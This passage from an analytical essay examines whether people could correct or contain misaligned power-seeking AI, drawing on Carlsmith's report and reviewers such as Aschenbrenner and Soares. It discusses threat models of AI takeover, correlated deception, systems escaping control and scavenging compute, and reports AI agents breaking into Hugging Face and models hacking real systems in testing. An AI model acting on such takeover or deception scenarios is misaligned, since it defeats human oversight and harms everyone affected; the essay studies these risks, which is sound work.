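All of these would contain the system at best. People would still have to delete it from the infected computers, and they would have to organise that work without the internet. Payments, traffic control and emergency services might be failing at the same time.

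Vermeer's last option is to use other AI tools. Some would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needed, while others would hunt it down and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than his other options, but they are highly speculative. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, while a loosely restricted one might become a new danger. The hunter's advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to scavenge for computing power.

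Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and try to prevent such a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he says would probably be better if authorities could identify the right targets. They are more likely to manage this for large models, which need scarce processors, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, puts much of his trust in control over computing power. Vermeer's pessimism applies most strongly to a system that has already spread almost everywhere.

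Governments would also need to know that an AI system was behind an attack before they could shut it down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that mistook an AI system's attack for another country's might retaliate against people whose help it needed to shut the system down.

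### Living with a system that people can't or won't remove

A reset may be possible but require greater sacrifices than people are willing to make. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that controls weapons so powerful that continuing to fight it would be extremely destructive. People might then end up sharing power with the system, through some compromise or by confining it to a limited area. He thinks this is more likely in a multipolar world and doesn't analyse it in depth.

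He doubts such an arrangement would be stable, since the system would keep getting chances to gain power as long as it existed. Suppose that shutting down the world's computers would cause ten years of hardship, while leaving the system alone carries a 5% chance each year that it takes over completely. In any given year, most governments would probably leave it alone. If they made the same choice for 20 years, the chance of a takeover would reach 64%.

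Removing the system could also become more disruptive in that time, as more hospitals, farms and power stations came to rely on it. Waiting would make more sense if people used the time to reduce the yearly risk, by tracking down copies or building replacements for the system's services.

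## Whether defenders could hold misaligned systems short of total disempowerment

People who can't get rid of a misaligned system may still be able to stop it from gaining much more power, as countries do with hostile neighbours for decades at a time. The correction premise is false if people keep a real share of power, even if some misaligned systems survive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called himself "less steeped in the AI debate", thought defenders would probably keep misaligned systems from totally disempowering humanity. His answers on the Open Philanthropy form give his views as of about July 2021. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar failures because damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible to him, but he gave the correction premise 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure.

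### Rivals that restrain one another

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, groups and nations that compete and so restrain one another. His main example is China, which he describes as a very misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He worries about China, but he thinks competition is generally very good at limiting such agents. His other example is Amazon, which is very powerful and has different aims from society's, but which society more or less steers towards useful ends.

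He expects a misaligned APS system to face similar limits. It would appear in a world that already had human-level language models, many specialised AI tools and other powerful organisations, all of which people could use against it. He also thinks people respond better to a threat of conquest than to a slow problem like climate change, and notes that countries organised an effective response when the Nazis tried to take over the world.

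He makes two exceptions. One is "foom", an explosive take-off in which a system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it. If someone in a garage could build an advanced APS system in a world like that of 2021, he wrote, "we are doomed". The other is long-run correlated deception, in which many systems behave well for years, are given more and more control, and then turn on people together. He thinks the case for catastrophe depends on one of these and is therefore narrower than Carlsmith claims.

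His 20% is not quite comparable with Carlsmith's 40%, because he mostly left out takeovers by systems that are only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects opera. He thinks people would fight a system with terrible aims and probably win, so the systems they failed to stop would tend to be ones they didn't much mind. But Carlsmith thinks that in most cases where the first five premises are true, people would badly want to stop what was happening and be unable to.

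### A balance of power that leaves people out

Carlsmith replied on the Open Philanthropy form that AI systems could keep one another in check while people lost power to all of them. He imagines several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. They are too evenly matched for any one to win, but people and their institutions can no longer compete with any of them. Similarly, the European empires of the late nineteenth century restrained one another while dividing up most of Africa.

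This is the main weakness in the comparison with China. The countries that restrain China have people as capable as China's own. Competition would protect people from misaligned AI only if they had something comparable on their side, and Carlsmith describes two ways they might:

- **Aligned APS systems.** People learn to build APS systems that do what they want, and these can compete with the misaligned ones.
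- **Other advantages.** People can't build such systems, but they make up for it with narrower AI tools, cybersecurity, control of computing power, existing armed forces, and useful work from misaligned systems that they keep under tight control.

Carlsmith thinks aligned systems would be better protection than defenders' other advantages, but aligned systems may be too hard to build, or the alignment tax may be too high for them to compete. He expects the other advantages to be a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He guesses that he and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how much these advantages would achieve.

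A temporary fix could be valuable if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to align stronger systems. Carlsmith agrees that early, less dangerous systems could help with that research, and calls this one of the main ways things could go well. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many years defenders could gain.

In his report, Carlsmith says the outcome depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own abilities. He expects people to have much better ways of detecting and resisting bad AI behaviour by the time APS systems exist. He also warns against assuming that a system that is better than humans can do anything.

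In the multipolar world where Carlsmith calls people's position tenuous, misaligned systems also drive most growth, so a small advantage can become a large one without any attack. Suppose misaligned systems control 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. The systems' share would be about 4% after ten years, when people might think they had contained the problem, but about 18% after 20 years and about half after 30.

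### What the defenders could use

Aschenbrenner thinks long-range planning is much harder to build than human-level language ability, so he expects APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI. Defenders would then have years to gain experience and build narrower AI tools. Carlsmith answers that planning and strategic awareness may be what makes a system good at science, strategy and persuasion, in which case tools without them would lose to APS systems. He thinks this is highly plausible but not guaranteed, and that it would be very reassuring if it were false.

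The gap Aschenbrenner expected between capable language models and agents looks shorter now than it did in 2021. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were language models that OpenAI had set to work as agents, not a separate technology that arrived long afterward. However, they were poor at predicting what anyone would check, so they still lacked much of the long-range planning that he considers the hard part.

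Aschenbrenner considers hacking central to how a system would gain power over infrastructure and armed forces, and he expects very advanced AI cyber defences. Carlsmith agrees that such defences would help a great deal if they worked, but attackers may keep the advantage, and a system could also gain power by paying, persuading or threatening people.

There is now some evidence that AI can help defenders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Anthropic had let a group of partners use the model to find and fix bugs before its public release.

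Such a head start could last for months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best models anyone can download were 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Defenders with early access to a closed model therefore have about half a year before criminals can download something similar. They have no head start against a misaligned frontier model, which would have the new abilities as soon as they did. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't repair every computer that has it, as the persistence of the Conficker worm showed.

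**Other AI systems.** Aschenbrenner doubts it would be very hard to tell one system to fight another, for example by countering its hacking or disinformation. Carlsmith replies that if the defending system is misaligned too, people must control its opportunities and incentives closely to make it fight the way they want. They would also be tempted to give it more freedom, resources and ability to help it win. Vermeer found the same difficulty with AI tools that hunt down a rogue system.

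**Control of computing power.** Aschenbrenner argues that a system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and that people could physically prevent this. The US Navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith agrees that it helps if power depends on computing, but he sees several problems:

- Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system could be dangerous with a small share. Building a biological weapon, for instance, might need laboratories more than chips.
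- The system could improve its own software and so do more with the chips it had.
- The computers might belong to a government or company that was using the system, and other governments might not be sure enough of the danger to attack.
- Defenders who couldn't build aligned systems that were good enough would get less use from their own chips.

Controlling computing power is therefore more promising for preventing a dangerous training run than for stopping a system that already exists. It works best when people know where the computers are and agree that they should act.

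Aschenbrenner thinks society is much too cautious about new technology, and that this caution would help. He cites the decision to suspend Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and the fact that no country infected volunteers to test vaccines faster in 2020, although doing so might have given it a huge advantage over its competitors. Carlsmith thinks this is worth remembering, but gives gain-of-function research as an example of too little caution. The vaccine was also fairly easy to suspend because the United States had others, whereas a country that depended on an AI system might have no replacement.

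### Whether the systems would fail together

Aschenbrenner thinks a takeover requires many AI systems to go wrong in the same way and deceive people together from the start, which he finds implausible. The US and Chinese militaries would each have strong reasons to make sure that their AI would fight the other's. To join forces, the two systems would have to overcome that basic programming. A conspiracy among many systems would also give each of them chances to make a mistake or betray the others.

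Carlsmith replies that Aschenbrenner has combined three different things:

- **Correlated misalignment** means that many systems have bad objectives. Carlsmith finds this very plausible, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. It could also happen if the known methods worked only on weaker systems or carried a very high alignment tax.
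- **Correlated deception** means that many systems deceive people. Carlsmith expects a lot of deception if misalignment is common, but each system could have its own reasons for it.
- **Collaboration** means that the systems work together. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but his argument doesn't need it.

The American and Chinese systems could therefore both be misaligned even if they were bitter enemies. Each might serve its own side until it had a good opportunity to take power for itself.

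Aschenbrenner describes people handing over control for ten years and then getting a terrible surprise, whereas Carlsmith expects systems to take much of their power without permission, a little at a time. A system might, for example, copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, or persuade a company to work for it. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that people would correct every power grab short of a complete takeover, but Carlsmith thinks some would go uncorrected and become part of "the background set of many problems" that the world lives with.

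Rivalry between AI systems could still help people in such a world. One system might truthfully expose another's deception, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to encourage this, although he considers it another temporary fix. If take-off is slow, he also expects misaligned systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful to trade and bargain with people rather than unite against them, which he calls a source of comfort.

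### Which kinds of take-off weaken correction

Carlsmith gives three reasons why a rapid rise in AI capabilities would make correction harder. People would have less time to learn from failures and respond to them, society would suffer more general disruption, and a lead of a few months would give its owner a larger advantage. But his five kinds of take-off affect defenders differently.

| Kind of take-off | How it could weaken correction | What could limit the effect |
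|---|---|---|
| Fast | Laws and safety practices can't keep up | Defences that people prepared earlier |
| Discontinuous | People plan for the old trend and prepare too little | A jump to a level that people can still control |
| Concentrated | Nobody has systems strong enough to oppose the leader's | A careful leader with aligned systems |
| Intelligence explosion | Defences go out of date while people are building them | Gains that spread quickly to many developers, or feedback that peters out |
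| Recursive self-improvement | A system may become much more dangerous after people lose control of it | A shortage of computing power or real-world data |

Only a concentrated take-off removes the rivals Aschenbrenner relies on. The other kinds can leave them in place but give them less time to act.

Carlsmith doesn't assume a concentrated take-off, but he finds one plausible even without a sudden leap by a small team. He worries that an actor with a realistic lead might turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition in the world. He answers the objection that no country or company has ever done this by arguing that advanced AI could bring more powerful technology and faster change than any past rival had, and that power has tended to become more centralised over time.

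### How far a system could get by thinking

Soares doubts that defenders could put up much resistance. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he argues that a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on deep, high-quality thought. His example is microscopic machines that spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks a mind that understood proteins well enough could make such machines using existing biology, since cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. It would need little more than an internet connection, because it could get money anonymously and hire people to do the physical work without meeting them.

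Soares also thinks the defenders have a harder task than the attacker. They need what he calls a pivotal action, which would stop any other AI system from destroying the world and leave control with someone or something that would use it well. An AI system with no concern for people could choose from many cruder, more destructive actions.

He expects power to rise sharply as the quality of thought improves. He says that someone who understands 90% of how to build the machines can't build machines that are 90% as effective, and that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's count of 1.4 billion brains is a poor measure of strength, because a smaller number of much better minds could defeat them.

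Carlsmith wasn't convinced that progress would be so abrupt. Microsoft Word improved gradually, and the first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet before later ones could cross the Atlantic. He also thought an almost successful attempt at such technology might be quite useful. Soares agreed that it would let people do many impressive things, but didn't think it would almost save the world.

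Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive, and thought that a model ten times larger might think much better. A commenter on the exchange pointed out that a six-year-old could grow up and train as an engineer in about 200,000 hours, leaving 800,000 hours for skilled work. Large amounts of weaker thought may therefore be enough if there is time to improve it.

Carlsmith also said that it is harder to describe how a total takeover would happen without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. A system that relied on persuasion, business or captured conventional weapons would face more obstacles. Soares replied that those technologies, along with direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics, were easily enough for his argument. He may be right about what is physically possible, but the defenders' chances depend on whether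 a system could do these things without years of experiments, and an argument about the power of thought can't settle that.

### The narrow band

Soares concludes that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. If capabilities rise quickly, developers might pass through the stage where systems can do only the first in a weekend. People would then seldom get a trillion-dollar disaster as a warning, and Soares expects they would fail to act on one if they did.

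Carlsmith was sympathetic to the point and said he had been thinking about raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where people lose all power. He had used a similar argument against Aschenbrenner, who imagined people containing a frightening incident and then adopting a worldwide moratorium. Carlsmith replied that a system able to frighten the world that much, yet unable to disempower humanity, might also fall within a narrow band of capability.

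Soares's argument is much stronger for one powerful system than for many weak ones. A system that could do $1 trillion of damage but expected to lose the fight afterwards would have a reason to wait, which narrows Soares's band further. But premise 4 counts total damage, so 1,000 systems that each caused $1 billion of damage would reach the threshold even if none of them was close to being able to take over the world.

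### Two kinds of world

How likely people are to stop a trillion-dollar failure depends on the kind of world in which it happens. The following invented numbers illustrate this, on the assumption that the first three premises are true.

Suppose that there is a 25% chance of a fast world, in which AI capabilities rise too quickly for most defences to work. In a fast world, high-impact failures are 95% likely, and they lead to the disempowerment of nearly everyone 90% of the time. In a slow world, high-impact failures are 55% likely, and they lead to disempowerment only 11% of the time. Out of 40,000 possible worlds, the results would be:

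| | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| High-impact failures | 9,500 | 16,500 | 26,000 |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 8,550 | 1,815 | 10,365 |

These numbers reproduce Carlsmith's probabilities. High-impact failures happen in 65% of the worlds, and about 40% of those worlds end in disempowerment.

Fast worlds make up 25% of all worlds but 37% of those with high-impact failures, because such failures are more common in them. Someone who learned that a trillion-dollar failure had happened should therefore raise their probability of a fast world from 25% to 37%. If they kept it at 25%, they would give premise 5 a probability of only 31%.

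Suppose a second person agrees about what would happen in each kind of world but thinks a fast world is 75% likely. High-impact failures then happen in 85% of worlds, and premise 5 rises to 77%. With Carlsmith's other probabilities unchanged, the total chance of existential catastrophe rises from about 5% to 13%. The two people disagree about the speed of AI progress, so they could argue for a long time about how good governments are at stopping rogue AI without finding the source of their disagreement.

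The result also depends on the 11% figure for slow worlds, which reflects optimism like Aschenbrenner's. Carlsmith's example of click-maximising systems shows how people could lose power gradually. If 30% of high-impact failures in slow worlds led to disempowerment, the probability of premise 5 would be 52% even for someone who thought a fast world only 25% likely.

### How close the competitors are in 2026

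So far, no developer has kept a long lead in publicly available AI. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and a model has typically led for about seven weeks.

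The lead sometimes passes between models from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, OpenAI replaced its own model in two of the first four changes. In the other two, Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI and OpenAI then retook the lead. These figures fit a multipolar world, but one with few companies at the top.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* put the average gap since January at four months, or about eight points on the index. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch warns that the real gap is probably larger, because companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor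 of two, so the four-month gap could be nearer eight months.

The best score at the frontier has also risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, with no sudden leap. So far, this favours Aschenbrenner's picture over an explosive take-off. It is weaker evidence against Soares, who thinks small improvements in thought can produce large jumps in what a system can do. The June 2026 surge in software vulnerabilities is a mild example, because the number of serious flaws more than tripled while the index rose at its usual rate.

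Close competition could also matter less if progress sped up, because a lead in time that is harmless today could become a very large lead in capability. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds about two points. If AI systems began to do most AI research and the pace rose tenfold, seven weeks would add about 19 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures measure competition between developers, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on competition between AI systems with different aims. Developers with similar training methods may produce systems with similar faults. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing. This fits Carlsmith's idea of correlated misalignment, although similar tests may also have encouraged similar behaviour.

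There is less evidence about collaboration. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face worked together, but they all came from OpenAI and had similar tasks. Their cooperation doesn't show whether OpenAI's agents would help or expose agents from a Chinese company. Researchers could test this by putting agents from different developers in the same contained environment and giving them a chance to report one another's misbehaviour.

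## How the reviewers scored the step, and whether it should be a step

Carlsmith put the probability that a trillion-dollar failure would end in the disempowerment of nearly everyone, which is the correction premise, at 40%. Eight of the 12 people whose reviews he published gave a higher figure, though three of those eight had a lower overall estimate than his. The superforecasters gave the premise 5%.

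### The question and the answers

Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers a form that asked, after each main part of the argument, "What rough probability would you place on the following claim?" The claim for premise 5 was worded almost exactly as in Carlsmith's report, and reviewers had to assume the first four premises were true. Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of their views. A footnote suggested that reviewers could estimate a probability by comparing bets. Someone who would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if an event happens thinks the event is less than 10% likely.

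The table ranks the answers by their probability for premise 5. The fourth column multiplies the probabilities for premises 4 and 5, which gives the chance of disempowerment if the first three premises are true. The last column shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he used that reviewer's figure for premise 5 and kept his own for the rest.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | Reviewer's overall estimate | Carlsmith's total with this premise 5 |
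|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% | above 77% | 12.2% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% | 12.2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% | 10.3% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% | 8.2% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% | 5.1% |
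| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 25% | 5% | 1.3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | above 80% | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% | below 0.13% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% | 0.06% |

Soares chose his figures for premises 4 and 5 quickly, to the nearest five percentage points, and his overall estimate comes from the three-premise version of the argument. The anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for the alignment premise, and Carlsmith thought this reviewer may have misread the last premise.

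The reviewers had read Carlsmith's probabilities before choosing their own, and some stayed close to them. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. But no reviewer repeated Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, so his figure seems to have influenced them less there.

### How much of each gap comes from premise 5

Lifland doubled premise 5, which alone would double Carlsmith's total. He also raised premise 3 from 40% to 75%. Together with smaller increases to premises 2 and 4, these changes bring his total to 30%.

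Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland have the three highest totals, and premise 5 accounts for more of their difference from Carlsmith than any other single premise. But if Carlsmith adopted their views on premise 5 alone, his total would reach only 10% to 12%. The rest of the gap comes from their greater pessimism about nearly every other premise. Levinstein's total of 12% is due more to the alignment premise, which he put at 65%.

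Nanda's estimate is the only one whose difference from Carlsmith's comes almost entirely from premise 5. Compared with Carlsmith, he thought alignment would be harder and the incentives to build APS systems weaker, but these two differences nearly cancel out.

Premise 5 explains less of the gap for most of the optimists:

- **Aschenbrenner** halved it, but he also gave APS systems only a 25% chance of being possible by 2070, and gave the last premise only 50%.
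- **Garfinkel** reduced it by a quarter. His 0.4% comes mainly from giving the alignment premise 15% and the first premise 30%.
- **Thorstad** divided it by 80, but he divided the alignment premise by 400.
- **Wallace** nearly doubled it and still reached only 2%, because he gave the first premise 10%.

The anonymous software engineer gave premise 5 a high probability without being pessimistic about correction. They gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance because they expected warning shots and corrective feedback loops to prevent them. Given the first three premises, they put the chance of disempowerment at 9%, about a third of Carlsmith's figure.

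Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was not one of these reviewers, put the total at about 3–4% and was more optimistic than Carlsmith that people would find remedies. If that were their only difference and it affected only premise 5, Shah's figure for the premise would be about 23–31%.

### What the reviewers said about correction

Garfinkel's comments on this step were the most detailed apart from Aschenbrenner's and Soares's. He found Carlsmith's discussion reasonably persuasive but didn't know what kind of process to imagine. On Open Philanthropy's form, he asked whether people might lose power piecemeal or in a particular disaster that settles the matter at once. In the piecemeal case, one set of AI systems would remove a "unit" of human agency one year and a different set would remove another the next. He thought the answer probably affected whether people could change course.

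Carlsmith replied that piecemeal loss could happen, but he was more optimistic that people would notice it and coordinate if it was slow. He put most weight on two other possibilities. In one, a subset of AI systems gains nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years, without a single rebellion or disaster causing it. Both leave people little time to respond, so his 40% depends heavily on the later stages being quick.

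Garfinkel also found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic, political unrest or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening than others. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might "outgrow" human institutions without damaging anything, perhaps by running their own successful economy and expanding into space much faster than people could. Premise 4 would then be false even though people had lost most of their influence, so the six-step total would not include this case.

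Another hard case is Garfinkel's benign dictator, a system that cares about human welfare and inequality but won't let anyone switch it off or change it. Such a system is uncorrected by Carlsmith's definition because it still holds power its designers didn't intend. But Carlsmith told Garfinkel that people who remained free to direct a great many resources as they wished would not be disempowered in the relevant sense. Premise 5 could therefore be false even if correction had failed.

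**Kokotajlo** thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to arrive in many ways. He also doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. These views explain his score of 95%.

**Nanda** wanted warning shots to have their own premise, because Carlsmith's structure mixes them with other reasons why premise 4 might be false, such as weak systems and cautious companies. Suppose a reader puts the chance of clear early warnings at 50%, and the chance of disempowerment at 10% with them and 42% without them. The overall chance of disempowerment is then 26%, the same as Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 combined. If the reader later becomes 90% sure that the warnings have arrived, the estimate falls to about 13%. Nanda's change lets a reader see where evidence like the 2026 incidents belongs, but the reader still has to decide whether those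 incidents are clear enough to count and whether 10% was too low.

**Levinstein** asked for more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages people might have other than intelligence. He also suggested that people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily. This possibility is hard to fit into a step about stopping systems, because people don't try to stop a transfer they have agreed to.

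**The software engineer** objected to the comparison with climate change because far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit carbon dioxide. The criticism is fair, since a dozen companies are easier to restrain than billions of emitters. But this advantage shrinks over time if other developers can match the leaders' systems within months, as they have been doing.

The computer scientist pointed out that warning shots and feedback loops might come from human misuse of AI. If criminals caused a disaster with an obedient system, governments might restrict AI before any misaligned system had done much harm. Carlsmith mentions only alignment failures as warnings, so he may understate how many chances people will get to react. The reviewer also thought Carlsmith neglected the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment.

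Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, which is different from expecting people to prevent it. The two remaining reviewers mainly objected to other steps. Tarsney was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures, and thought that people in disempowerment scenarios might have been wrong not to give the systems power. Wallace wrote mainly about timelines and how developers will give AI systems goals. They therefore gave little argument about correction itself to support their 50% and 75% for premise 5.

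### The superforecasters

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, compared with his 65%, 80% and 40%. Their figures put the chance that all three are true at about 42%, twice his estimate.

They were far more optimistic about what would happen next. They put high-impact failures (premise 4) at 25%, compared with his 65%, and disempowerment (premise 5) at 5%, compared with his 40%. They gave 40% to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (premise 6), compared with his 95%. Replacing his figure for premise 5 with theirs cuts the total by a factor of eight, which is more than replacing his figures for premises 4 and 6 together.

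Multiplying the reviewers' medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, 0.5% of disempowerment and 0.2% of existential catastrophe. But when they estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, about five times as high. Part of the difference may arise because the product of six medians need not equal the median of the reviewers' individual products. Estimating the steps separately could also have led them to a figure lower than they believed. For premise 5 alone to account for the whole difference, its probability would have to be about 24%.

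The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters added their own judgments. The published medians come from a final round of updates in May 2023, so they reflect more discussion than the twelve reviews do.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They thought AGI was 40% likely by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. These questions use different definitions and a much later deadline, so the answers don't contradict the 1%. But they suggest that the forecasters were less optimistic about correction over a longer period.

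Carlsmith did not move far towards the reviewers' view. Their written arguments had changed his mind little, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would think the risk lower than he did. But he admitted that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried. He was particularly reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, which he considered largely a question of ethics.

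This last reason doesn't help him with premise 5, which isn't a question of ethics. The forecasters' skill in judging how institutions behave in a crisis is relevant to whether governments would contain a rogue system. But their records come from events that resemble earlier ones, and no government has faced an opponent that plans better than its own officials. Their 5% would also be easier to understand if they pictured a trillion dollars of damage as something like a financial crash, which would be weak evidence that the systems responsible could take over.

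### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces low numbers whatever the subject. If someone splits a claim into *n* steps and, to look reasonably uncertain, gives each a probability near 50%, the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

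Soares's example of the multiple-stage fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance of getting through them all. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, but Soares thinks Silver overlooked what the stages had in common. A candidate who survives the first two stages probably has some strength that will help in the others.

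Soares thinks that if the first few steps of an argument come true, the process that picked them was probably right about something, and the remaining steps become much more likely. Later steps should therefore have more extreme probabilities than earlier ones. This criticism applies to premise 5 more than to most because it comes late in the list, and Carlsmith himself thinks that a world that has got that far is in a dire state.

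Carlsmith accepted the point about correlation but not the conclusion that the steps should be dropped. He thinks some arguments are conjunctive, meaning that several separate things must all happen. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging this prediction should break it into parts. He told Soares that the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any hidden common cause a separate premise.

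By this standard, Carlsmith thinks even the shortest argument about AI needs at least two stages, because AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result. He considers three close to the minimum, and thinks reasonable people can have largely separate doubts about each of his six. For example, how easy alignment is has little to do with how well governments respond. He names three possible common causes that could link the stages: fast or concentrated take-off, general incompetence in civilisation, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is right about AI in general.

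The first two of these affect both premises 4 and 5, as the example of fast and slow worlds showed for take-off. Governments that ignored small incidents would probably also respond badly to a large one. So Carlsmith's defence works better for separating alignment from correction than for separating early correction from late correction. Garfinkel's difficulty in judging premises 4 and 5 separately supports this. The combined column in the table is a safer guide to a reviewer's view of correction than premise 5 alone, although it also reflects factors unrelated to correction, such as cautious companies.

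There is some evidence that splitting the argument into steps modestly lowers people's estimates. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares tested himself by choosing quick numbers for all six premises and got 69%, compared with 77% from three. But both men suspected the fallacy in advance, so they may have expected the product to be too low.

### Survival as a list of conditions

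Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument allows many ways to survive but only one way to reach catastrophe. In the six-step argument, people are safe if any premise is false. Carlsmith's positive restatement doesn't change this, because people still need only one thing to go right.

As an alternative, Soares sketched an argument in which people survive only if three things are all true:

1. They have at least 20 years to prepare.
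2. The technical challenge of alignment is fairly easy.
3. Researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently.

Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that a cautious person can reach a high or a low risk depending on whether the list sets out what catastrophe requires or what survival requires.

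Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. If people had a 30% chance of surviving without all three, the overall chance of survival would be about 46%. Soares's list also has no entry for stopping a system after it has started to misbehave. Anyone who believes in late correction would count it as another route to survival, and premise 5 measures that belief. The list can't show that correction fails, because it assumes that correction won't save people.

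Carlsmith suggested another way to shorten the argument, by estimating the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how dangerous it would be. Someone who gave them a 10% chance of being right that doom is 90% likely would get at least 9% from that possibility alone. Kokotajlo made a similar argument for deferring at least a little to the pessimists. But the same reasoning supports some deference to the superforecasters, and it provides no information about how correction would go.

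### Avoiding one catastrophe and reaching safety

Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which strong players look for positions from which they are likely to win rather than only trying to survive the next turn. He thought Carlsmith should likewise ask how people could reach a state where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. One such state might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safe AI tools that watch for dangerous systems, and extensive alignment research.

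The two ways of asking should give the same answer. But Lifland thought Carlsmith's version would make readers too optimistic, because they would imagine one system or group of systems, ask whether people could stop it, and forget that the next developer could build another. He also agreed with Soares that people hesitate to give very high probabilities, although the number of actors might justify them.

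Premise 5 is especially open to this mistake. It covers all the power-seeking that follows from premise 4 until 2070, but a reader may picture a single crisis. Suppose there are five separate trillion-dollar failures, each with a 10% chance of escaping control for good. A reader who thinks of one failure would answer 10%, but the correct answer is 41%. If correcting each failure taught people enough to halve the next risk, the answer would be about 18%. The right figure depends on whether correcting a failure also makes the next one less likely. Carlsmith discusses this in his report, but the premise doesn't mention it.

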